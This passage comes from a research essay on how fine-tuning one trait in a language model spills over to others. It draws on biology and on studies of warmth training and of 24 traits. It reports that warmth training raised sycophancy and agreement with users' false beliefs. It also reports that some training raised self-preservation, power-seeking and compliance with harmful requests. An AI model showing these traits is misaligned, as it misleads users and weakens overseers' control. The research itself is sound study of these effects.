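We also can't divide the credit between them. Suppose that a push of 1 on A raises B by r × s, where r is the correlation between the traits in the pretraining text and s is how far the network turns that correlation into shared parameters. If r is 0.6 and s is 1, B rises by 0.6. Reducing either r or s to zero removes the whole rise. If we credited each factor with what its removal prevents, the credits would add up to 1.2, twice the actual rise. In the two-parameter network, by contrast, the contributions of 0.6 and 0.3 were separate terms in a sum, so we could say that shared parameters caused two thirds of the change.

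The timing of the rebalancing also matters, because by the time fine-tuning starts, the parameters are already shared and a purely medical dataset contains no financial advice to rebalance. A researcher who varied the medical examples and still saw the financial advice get worse might conclude that the data were not responsible, which would be true of the fine-tuning data but not of the pretraining data.

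Some side effects of shared parameters do not have this history. If two features lie close together by accident, rebalancing the pretraining text would change nothing. In Askin and colleagues' artificial language, a change in one task spread to others although no author in the pretraining text had linked them. For large language models, researchers have evidence for individual parts of the chain, such as the persona features, but not yet for all of it.

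### Constraints that selection built

In biology, selection can also create a correlation that later limits what selection can do. Sinervo and Svensson (2002), in *Correlational selection and the evolution of genomic architecture*, expect a correlation built by correlational selection to decay within a few generations unless the selection is strong and chronic. Suppose that selection by predators has linked stripes to fleeing in a straight line in a population of snakes, and the predators then disappear while something else starts to favour stripes alone. For a few generations, the way the snakes flee would still change along with their skin pattern. The correlation would be both an adaptation to the old predators and a constraint on the response to the new conditions.

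Selection may also have a more lasting effect by changing what new mutations do. In *Multivariate selection and the making and breaking of mutational pleiotropy*, Svensson argues that selection on several traits directly shapes the G matrix and indirectly shapes the M matrix, which contains the variances and covariances that new mutations add. Predicting evolution over long periods therefore requires knowing which mutations will arise, in addition to Lande's equation. *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance*, a study of the tree *Eucalyptus globulus*, similarly argues that how well genetic constraints predict evolution may depend on whether G stays stable, or changes predictably, over the period in question.

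For a language model, the trait kernel K is close to fixed over a short fine-tuning run, so it acts as a constraint. Over the whole of training, though, K is a product of pretraining. A company that pretrains its own models can therefore get a different K by changing the pretraining text, while a customer who can only fine-tune the finished model has to work with the existing K.

Selection may, however, build a correlation without favouring the correlation itself. In fruit flies, wings vary genetically within a species in the same directions in which species have diverged, yet wing shape has evolved far more slowly than the available variation allows. One proposed explanation is correlational selection, which favours particular combinations of wing traits. Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, simulated populations in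 which selection acted on wing size alone and mutations had the pleiotropic effects measured in real flies. This was enough to reproduce both the match and the slow divergence.

Cai then compared the structure of G under the two accounts. Correlational selection that favoured the same combinations as mutation left G with about the same effective number of dimensions as M, between 1.8 and 1.9. Selection on size alone used up variation along the main axis and raised the number to between 2.1 and 2.2. The number for real flies was higher still, which fits selection on size better but suggests that other factors are involved. Cai ran only five simulations per scenario at each strength of selection and treats the two scenarios as idealized extremes. Similarly, in models, a K that matches the correlations in human text doesn't by itself show that pretraining favoured the combinations. Researchers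 would also need to know how K would have looked if pretraining hadn't favoured them.

### Two concepts of constraint

The question is difficult partly because "constraint" has two meanings. *Two Concepts of Constraint* (Amundson, 1994) distinguishes constraints on form from constraints on adaptation. A constraint on form limits or biases the variants that an organism's development can produce, whatever their fitness. A constraint on adaptation prevents an organism from being as well suited to its environment as it otherwise could be.

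Amundson's main example is the way leaves spiral up a stem. Most such plants have one of a few patterns that correspond to neighbouring numbers in the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). In a 3/5 pattern, for instance, each leaf sits directly above the leaf five places before it, and the spiral circles the stem three times between them. G. J. Mitchison explained these patterns by how plants grow. Fibonacci patterns result if existing leaves and the growing tip release an inhibitor and each new leaf forms at the first place where the inhibitor is weak enough.

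K. J. Niklas instead used computer simulations to study how much light the leaves catch. Some patterns caught less than others, but a plant could make up the loss by tilting its leaves or spacing them further apart. Niklas concluded that the pattern was not strictly a developmental constraint. Amundson replies that it is a constraint on form, because only certain patterns are available, but that it need not be a constraint on adaptation. A constraint on form becomes one on adaptation only when the environment would favour a variant that development can't produce.

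A model entering fine-tuning is under a constraint on form. K describes how traits tend to change together when the parameters change slightly, and we can calculate it without knowing the fine-tuning loss. Amundson discusses a thought experiment by the biologist Pere Alberch that similarly separates constraint from selection in animals. A population breeds for many generations with as little selection and as much mutation as possible, and we then check whether its forms still fall into the same clusters. The equivalent for a model is the set of randomly altered copies whose trait covariances are proportional to K. Any correlation between traits across these copies is independent of the fine-tuning objective, although pretraining may have strongly influenced it.

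Whether K also constrains adaptation depends on what the developer trains for. If the loss covers only medical advice, worse financial advice does not raise it. If the developer adds good financial advice to the examples, the overlap makes the loss harder to reduce. Even then, changes elsewhere in the network might compensate. This seems possible because when Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized the features behind broad misconduct, their model still learned the narrow task with only a modest increase in training loss.

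An overlap can also help when training pushes both traits in the same direction, which is one reason not to treat "constraint" as a synonym for "defect". In *From developmental constraint to evolvability*, Brigandt describes how the term became less prominent during the 1990s as biologists turned to evolvability, the capacity to evolve.

### Warmth and accuracy

The explanations can be hard to tell apart in practice, even with good controls, as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) shows. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers, and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in a warmer style while preserving its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself.

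The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Before the training, the models gave wrong answers to between 4 and 35 per cent of the questions, depending on the test. Afterwards, the error rate was higher on all four tests, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The researchers also varied what the user wrote alongside the question:

| What the user added | Extra errors in warm models, in percentage points |
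|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. Overall, the warm models were more likely than the originals to agree with a user who was wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran four controls. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

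For the third control, they trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. The cold models' error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, which makes it unlikely that the warm models' errors were a general effect of fine-tuning. Finally, they put the warmth instructions in a prompt to the original versions of the same three models, without any training. Accuracy often fell too, but the drops were smaller and less consistent.

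It is implausible that warmth training favoured warmth and agreement with false beliefs as an optimized package. The model was trained to imitate the rewritten answers, and if those answers kept their facts, agreeing with false beliefs would not have lowered the loss. Earlier stages of training could have favoured the combination. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, since people soften hard truths and tell white lies to preserve relationships. If so, a model would predict text better by expecting warm speakers to be accommodating. They also suggest that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during preference training. If raters forgave errors more readily in warm answers, the reward contained a cross-term between the two traits. They did not test either suggestion.

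Shared parameters would naturally explain the fine-tuning result, in which the examples trained the models to be warmer and the models also became readier to agree. The prompt experiment supports this to some extent, because it suggests that the two traits were already connected before the training. The cold models are harder to interpret. In the one-step equation, an equal push in the opposite direction would lower errors by as much as warmth training raised them, yet two of the three cold models stayed close to their originals. Perhaps the originals were already fairly direct, so cold training pushed them less. The researchers did not look inside the models for parameters or features that affect both traits.

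A data artifact in the fine-tuning examples also remains possible. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the rewriting instructions, which told GPT-4o to preserve all factual details but also to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. GPT-4o may sometimes have softened a correction as a result. The researchers compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, but if one in 50 rewrites had this fault, a random sample of that size would miss it 36 per cent of the time. The cold control can't rule this out, because the cold answers were written without an instruction to validate feelings. The prompt experiment suggests that faulty examples are not the whole cause, since it used none. But its instructions came from the same source, so they may have encouraged agreement directly.

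Measurement error is a smaller concern. GPT-4o graded the four tests on which accuracy fell, while fixed rules scored the knowledge and mathematics tests, on which accuracy mostly did not fall. If GPT-4o counted sympathy as agreement, that would produce some of this pattern. The researchers checked its grades against human labels on 235 answers from the four tests, which makes a large bias of this kind less likely.

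The controls therefore rule out general damage, shorter answers and fine-tuning itself. A chain that began in human conversation or preference training remains possible, as do faults in the rewritten examples, and both could contribute. Unlike the steps of the chain, these two sources would contribute separately, so a further experiment could measure how much each adds.

### What a testable claim has to specify

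"Warmth and inaccuracy go together because of shared parameters" is too vague to test. A testable claim has to specify the training stage it concerns, the set of models in which the correlation should appear, and the intervention that would remove it. For the warmth study, the claims could be:

| Claim | Training stage | Models to compare | Intervention that should remove the link |
|---|---|---|---|
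| Optimized package | Pretraining | Models pretrained on ordinary and rebalanced text, each before and after warmth training | Rebalancing the text so that warm speakers contradict people as often as cold ones do |
| Shared-parameter side effect | Warmth training | Copies of one model, trained with and without the block | Blocking the features that affect both warmth and agreement |
| Data artifact | Warmth training | Copies of one model, trained on different rewrites | Replacing rewritten answers that soften or omit a correction |

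The stage matters because the combination may have lowered the loss in pretraining but not in warmth training. The set of models matters because Ibrahim and colleagues compared each warm model with its own original. Across assistants from different companies, the correlation could have the opposite sign without contradicting the study's finding, for instance if the companies with the most accurate models also worked hardest to make them pleasant.

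Naming the intervention shows which claims conflict. The first two rows could both be correct, since rebalancing the pretraining text and blocking the shared features would interrupt the same causal chain at different points. If blocking removed the link and rebalancing did not, the features would still be shared, but not because of how warm people talk. If better rewrites removed the whole effect, the first two claims would both be wrong about this training run, even if they were right about the effect of the prompt.

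## Experiments that can separate the explanations

A link between two traits can depend on the training data, on the network or on the training method. An experimenter can find out which by varying one of these and keeping the others the same, or by training two traits in both orders. Each design has a rough counterpart in biology, and the three explanations predict different results:

| Design | Optimized package | Shared-parameter side effect | Data artifact | Biological counterpart |
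|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the data, keep the architecture | The link appears only where combining the traits lowers the loss | The link survives a change of fine-tuning examples | The link follows the traits that the examples show together | Populations of one species in different lakes |
| Change the architecture, keep the data | The link survives | The link changes | The link survives | Different species in similar lakes |
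| Change the training method, keep the target trait | The link appears only under methods that reward the combination | Equal pushes cause similar spillover under every method | The link weakens when the model stops imitating the examples | Lines selected for one trait by different tests |
| Train A then B, and B then A | Training on one trait alone does not move the other | Equal pushes cause equal spillover in both directions | Spillover can go one way, if only A's examples also show B | Lines selected on one of two traits, like the seed beetles |

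The predictions for an optimized package apply only to the stage of training that favoured the combination. If pretraining favoured it, the combination is already part of the trait kernel K when fine-tuning begins, so in a fine-tuning experiment it looks like any other side effect of shared parameters. Researchers have to change the pretraining text to detect such a package.

Correlations across finished models are a poor substitute for these experiments. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 27,803 records of 80 released models carrying out tasks and found six stable dimensions of behaviour. Newer models planned more and used less energetic language. Planning and subdued language would therefore tend to occur together across the 80 models even if neither affected the other, because developers changed both between generations.

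### The 24-trait study

Hunter and colleagues varied both the model and the method for the same 24 traits. They pushed models towards each trait with a written instruction, worked examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers did not use written instructions with the base version or worked examples with Nemotron, which left 240 runs.

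The researchers discarded 24 of these runs because the target trait hardly moved. The discarded runs were not a random sample, because supervised fine-tuning for agreeableness and for caring about the user failed in both assistant models. The supervised results for training on those two traits therefore come only from the base version.

The researchers also tried to keep unintended traits out of the examples. They scored every example answer on all the other traits, removed questions whose answers differed too much on more than one of them, and had a model write replacements. This should reduce data artifacts, although it can only detect traits among the 24.

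To measure spillover, they converted each answer's 0–100 score into log-odds, averaged these over the test questions, and divided by the trait's standard deviation. Spillover is the change in this value. Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 99 counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 90 (2.04 and 2.15 before the division). On the raw scale, a trait that started near 0 or 100 would hardly seem to move. Typical spillover was about a quarter of the change in the target trait.

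Some of the links are unexpected. Averaged over the three models, supervised fine-tuning on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. Training models to claim they are sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10. Training on virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, raised spitefulness by 0.56.

Hunter and colleagues then asked what would have predicted the spillover from supervised fine-tuning:

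| Basis for the forecast | Correlation with the measured spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other models | 0.71 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning in the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, after reading the tests | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples with no target trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
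| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The mirrored measurement (train B, measure A) | 0.18 |

If spillover were purely a side effect of shared parameters, with K as its only source, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning should produce much the same pattern, but their results correlate at only 0.42. Random variation between single runs would lower the correlation but can't fully explain the low figure, because the reinforcement learning results from different models agreed better with each other, at 0.63. The two methods must therefore differ systematically, either in what they train directly or in how far they move the network from its starting point.

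Hunter and colleagues used correlations between human traits to test whether models have learned combinations of traits from human authors, as the persona selection model suggests. They matched each trait to its nearest human counterpart and listed published correlations between the counterparts, and Claude Opus 5.5 used the list to predict the spillover. The forecast did a little better for the pairs with the strongest human evidence (0.41) than it did overall (0.32). It failed badly for cooperation. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable, but training on cooperation lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. The overall figure may understate the resemblance to human psychology, because the forecast also depends on the researchers' choice of counterparts and on Claude's estimates. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona account points in the right direction but doesn't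 explain why the method matters.

They also looked for groups of traits that rose and fell together across the altered versions of each model. Three groups accounted for about half of the variance:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy
- agreeableness and care for the user, with punitiveness at the opposite end
- honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics

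The groups matched closely between the models, with a similarity of at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity for shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. But this analysis pooled all the methods, and the supervised runs alone supported only one or two groups.

The groups were harder to find in the network's activations than in its behaviour. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits and recorded how each run changed the model's activations on neutral prompts. Only one of that version's six behavioural groups reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance. Traits that behaved as opposites did not correspond to opposite changes in the activations.

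### A shift that almost any fine-tuning causes

Part of the measured spillover has little to do with the trait being trained. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of each model on examples that resembled the trait-training examples but were not meant to teach any trait. These copies are a control, like the unselected foxes in Belyaev's experiment. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on the neutral examples shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did.

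The researchers also averaged the spillover onto each trait from training on all the others. This gives a second estimate of the general fine-tuning shift, and for Qwen3.5-9B it was larger:

| Trait | Average shift after training on other traits | Shift after neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

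The average shift moved Qwen3.5-9B towards its base version. Across the 24 traits, it correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two versions. Some of this correlation could arise because traits near the ends of the scale tend to move towards the middle after any disturbance, but it was still 0.72 after the researchers adjusted for starting levels. They suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes part of the assistant training. That can't be the only cause of such shifts, because the activation changes in Qwen3-8B-Base also shared a large component, and that model had no assistant training to undo.

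Compliance in Qwen3.5-9B rose by 0.56 on average when the model was trained for something other than cooperation, so a good part of the rise seen after cooperation training may come from fine-tuning in general. Someone who trained the model only for cooperation could easily attribute the whole rise to cooperation.

Some runs change a model more than others. The copies that change most would both comply more with harmful requests and claim sentience more often, so the two traits would be correlated without any specific link between them. A shift that was identical in every copy would not have this effect, because adding the same amount to every score leaves correlations unchanged. Before looking for groups of traits, the researchers subtracted the average spillover for each method, which removes the common part of the shift but not the differences in its strength.

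The model that writes the training examples can also influence how the fine-tuned model's behaviour shifts. In another early experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers written by three other models, again with no target trait. They then compared Llama's shifts with how each of those models had differed from Llama before fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, but 0.38 for a Nemotron model, which was no better than chance.

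In the main study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the examples, whatever the target trait. Fine-tuning on any of the 24 traits may therefore have also taught some of Claude's other habits, and this data artifact would be present in nearly every supervised run. Researchers could measure its size by having several models write examples of the same trait.

### Mirrored measurements

The trait kernel K is symmetric, so if shared parameters are the only source of spillover, equal pushes on A and B should cause equal spillover in both directions. Hunter and colleagues tested this by predicting the effect of A on B from the measured effect of B on A. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.56 under reinforcement learning but only 0.18 under supervised fine-tuning. For example, supervised training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training on narcissism lowered honesty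 and humility by only 0.08.

A trait already near the end of its scale can move in only one direction, which can create asymmetry. The researchers allowed for this by leaving out forecasts based on such a trait's failure to move. They did not adjust for the size of the push, and unequal pushes alone can make spillover uneven.

The methods may differ because reinforcement learning comes closer to pushing on a single trait than supervised fine-tuning does. In reinforcement learning the reward was the score for the target trait, so training favoured a feature of the answers only if it helped to raise that score. In supervised fine-tuning the loss covers every word of the demonstrations, so training also pushes the model towards their length, their tone and any opinions they express. This explanation is an inference from the equation for K, and Hunter and colleagues did not test why the methods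 differ.

The two-trait example shows how the extra pushes would break the symmetry. With an overlap of 0.6, a push of 1 on either trait alone raises the other by 0.6. Now suppose that A's demonstrations also push B by 0.3, while B's demonstrations don't push A. Training on A then raises B by 0.9, but training on B raises A by only 0.6.

The general fine-tuning shift could have a similar effect. If it were the only source of spillover in Qwen3.5-9B, training on claims of sentience would lower care for the user by 0.99, while training on care for the user would raise claims of sentience by 0.72. Subtracting each trait's average shift before comparing the two directions of spillover would remove this problem.

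Siboni and Rostami (2026) included such a correction when they studied a different kind of spillover in *A helps B while B hurts A*. They generated eight kinds of exercise from 110 papers on the control of movement. They fine-tuned each model on a 6,000-example mixture of these exercises and tested it on a kind left out of its training. They measured how much each kind helped or hurt compared with the average kind, so any shift common to all the training would cancel out.

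Spillover between skills was still very uneven. The effect of training one skill on another correlated with the reverse effect at between 0.26 and 0.30, and in half of the 28 pairs on Qwen3-32B the two effects differed by more than the estimated error. Training that model on definitions raised its accuracy on questions that require several facts by 5.3 percentage points, while training it on those questions lowered its accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. This is only indirect evidence, because Siboni and Rostami measured skills rather than behavioural traits. All their runs used supervised fine-tuning, and repeating some of them with a reward for correct answers would help to test the inference about pushes on a single trait.

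Even a perfectly symmetric result would not prove that the spillover came from shared parameters. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same grader supplied the rewards and the final scores. If it gave extra marks for a confident tone when scoring both A and B, rewarding either trait would teach the model to sound confident and raise both scores. The resulting symmetric spillover would be an artifact of measurement. Using one grader for the rewards and another for the final scores would reduce this risk.

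### Training two traits in both orders

If one copy is trained on A and then B, and another on B and then A, comparing the finished copies is not a very informative test of symmetry, because most of what shared parameters do is the same in both orders. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) works out the difference for one step of gradient descent on each dataset.

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the start, and let H_A and H_B be the matrices that describe how each gradient changes as the parameters change. A step on A moves the parameters by −ηg_A. By then the gradient for B has become approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A, so the two steps together move the parameters by

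−η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

In the opposite order, the last term is η²H_A g_B. The difference between the finished models is therefore about

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The spillover given by K is proportional to the learning rate η and is the same in both orders. Halving η halves that spillover but cuts the difference between the orders to a quarter. Comparing the finished copies therefore mostly tests whether the gradients stayed constant during training, which affects how reliable the equation for K is over a long run.

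It is better to compare the copies halfway through, when one has trained only on A and the other only on B. At that point the experiment is the same as the mirrored measurement.

Sweeney used the formula to predict which order of training on two instruction datasets would give a language model the lower loss on a third. The predictions were right 98 per cent of the time after one step on each dataset and 73 per cent after twenty. These experiments trained only a small part of each network, so they don't show how quickly the approximation fails when all the parameters are trained.

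Forgetting also complicates comparisons of training order. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on four customer-support tasks in sequence. The first task was recognizing what a customer wanted, and the model's score on it fell from 99.5 to 25.9 by the end. When the researchers reversed the order, so that this task came last, its score was 98.9. In a study of traits, trait A might likewise look weaker after A-then-B than after B-then-A, even if training on B had no particular effect on A. Training a third copy on A and then on neutral examples would show how much of the loss was ordinary forgetting.

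### What agreement between models can show

In the study of 24 traits, the best predictor of the spillover in one model was the spillover in the others, with an agreement of 0.71. All three explanations predict agreement between models that have enough in common, so this result doesn't establish that the pattern is independent of the network. Similar pretraining text could have favoured the same packages, similar architectures could lead to similar sharing of parameters, and identical fine-tuning examples could carry the same artifacts.

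All three models combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers. Qwen3.5-9B and its base version share their architecture and pretraining. *dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026) reports that this architecture has 24 recurrent layers, which compress the preceding text into a summary of fixed size, and 8 attention layers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a larger and more elaborate network, which sends each word-piece through a small selection of its many specialized modules.

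The training histories also overlap, because NVIDIA used Qwen3 models to write some of Nemotron's pretraining text and built the reward model for one stage of Nemotron's later training on Qwen3. Nemotron is therefore not a fully independent comparison, though it is more independent than the base version of Qwen3.5-9B.

Siboni and Rostami come closer to separating the effects of the model from those of the data. When they switched from Qwen3-32B to a Mistral model and kept the same exercises, the two tables of effects correlated at 0.88. When they kept Qwen3-32B and generated new exercises from summaries of cancer research, the correlation was below 0.55. They conclude that the effects are a property of the data. The comparison is somewhat biased toward that conclusion, because the cancer exercises also had much smaller pools of training examples and a much smaller test.

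Models that differ more can respond differently to the same examples. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both models' instruction datasets, with three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then scored the fine-tuned models on 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when a question gives a treatment's survival rate rather than its death rate.

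The fine-tuned models grouped more by their pretrained starting point than by their fine-tuning data. On a clustering measure where 1 would mean perfectly separate groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. The models therefore did cluster by pretraining, but only loosely. For two biases that ran in opposite directions in the original models, most of the fine-tuned models kept the direction of their pretrained model even after the datasets were swapped.

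This crossed design is stronger than a comparison of finished models, but it can't separate the effects of architecture and pretraining text. OLMo continues a text from left to right, whereas T5 processes the input in one part and generates the output in another. The two models were also trained on different text. Either difference might explain why they responded differently.

Separating the effects of architecture and text requires pretraining different architectures on the same text. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, did this with a transformer, which relies on attention throughout, and with Mamba and RWKV, two designs that carry information forward in a state of fixed size. They trained six copies of each on OpenWebText and gave matching copies the same passages in the same order. After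 only 80 of the 4,000 training steps, the networks' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, even between different architectures.

They also examined transformers that other researchers had trained on The Pile, a different collection of text. These models went through the same stages of learning. Their predictions first followed how common each word is, and later followed longer sequences of words. The comparison therefore varies both the architecture and the text, but not in every combination, because only transformers had trained on The Pile.

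Michaelov and colleagues measured word prediction, not personality traits. Much of the agreement came from simple properties of language, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the words before it. Two networks could agree on nearly all of that and still differ in how they respond to insults or flattery. At 130 to 169 million parameters, the networks were also too small to work as assistants.

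Networks that give the same answers can have different trait kernels. Suppose traits A and B are both zero in two networks. In the first network, a single parameter raises both traits, and in the second, each trait has its own parameter. No test of their present behaviour could distinguish them, but training on A would raise B only in the first. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes something like this in language models. After supervised fine-tuning, versions of a model that matched on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability still diverged when they received the same further training. The difference came from the data they had been trained on at the end of pretraining.

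### The missing experiment

No study has yet varied the data, the architecture and the objective together and measured the spillover between traits. Changing the objective alone is hard. When Hunter and colleagues switched from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, they also changed the training data, because the model then learned from its own answers.

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives, including ordinary imitation and inoculation prompting, using the same subject matter, architecture and optimizer settings. Results for five models grouped mainly by model after a small amount of training, but began to group by objective after sixteen times as much. At that stage, ordinary imitation increased the models' agreement with statements expressing narcissism and similar dark traits. A version of imitation that penalized departures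 from the original model caused no significant change, and neither did ORPO, which combines imitation with preferences between pairs of answers.

These results suggest that the objective affects which traits change, but they are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, preference methods need a rejected answer for each preferred one, and the researchers used unsafe answers, so changing the objective also added new data. Second, the methods taught the target skill to different degrees. After the longest training on mathematics, one model solved 73.5 per cent of problems with inoculation prompting but only 60 per cent with ORPO. A method that changes the target skill less would probably also cause less spillover.

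The study of 24 traits also has limits, most of which the researchers point out. They ran each combination of trait, method and model with one random seed. One language model graded all the answers, although its scores on a sample of 1,200 correlated at 0.92 with those of a second grader. No demonstration expresses only one trait, because any natural answer also contains hints about its author's other habits. Hunter and colleagues therefore say they can't cleanly separate the effects of the examples from those of the model or the training process.

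A crossed experiment could address these problems. Researchers would pretrain two architectures on two versions of the same text, one ordinary and one rebalanced so that authors' traits are less correlated. They would then train every network towards trait A in three ways:

- by imitating examples in which B is also common
- by imitating examples in which B is no more common than in the network's own answers
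- by rewarding a score for A alone

With three seeds for each pretrained network, this experiment would take 12 pretraining runs. Tice and colleagues pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters for their study of text about AI, so the experiment would take a lot of compute but be feasible. Researchers would also need to fine-tune a copy of each network on neutral examples to measure the general shift from fine-tuning. They should compare the networks at equal gains in A and use different graders for A and B.

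If the link between A and B were an artifact of the fine-tuning examples, it would appear mainly in the networks trained to imitate the first set. If pretraining had favoured the combination, rebalancing the pretraining text would weaken the link in both architectures and under all three kinds of training. If the features for A and B were close together only because the network lacked room to separate them, the link would depend on the architecture and remain after the rebalancing.

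Changing both the text and the architecture also makes it possible to tell a chain of causes from separate causes. In the earlier example of a chain, spillover was r × s, the correlation in the text times how far the network turns it into shared parameters. Let rebalancing cut r from 0.6 to 0.3, and let the second architecture cut s from 1 to 0.5. Alternatively, suppose that the text and the architecture each contribute 0.3 independently, and that each change removes one contribution:

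| Networks compared | Spillover if the causes form a chain | Spillover if the causes are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, first architecture | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rebalanced text, first architecture | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary text, second architecture | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rebalanced text, second architecture | 0.15 | 0 |

The two cases give different results only in the network with both changes, so an experimenter who changed one thing at a time could not distinguish them. Detecting a difference as small as 0.15 would probably take several seeds.

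The hardest step is rebalancing the text, since nobody has labelled the authors' traits in a pretraining collection. Researchers could begin with an invented language like the one Askin and colleagues used, where they can decide which habits each author has. The traits would then be only simple rules for choosing symbols, but the networks would need so little compute that researchers could train them in every combination.
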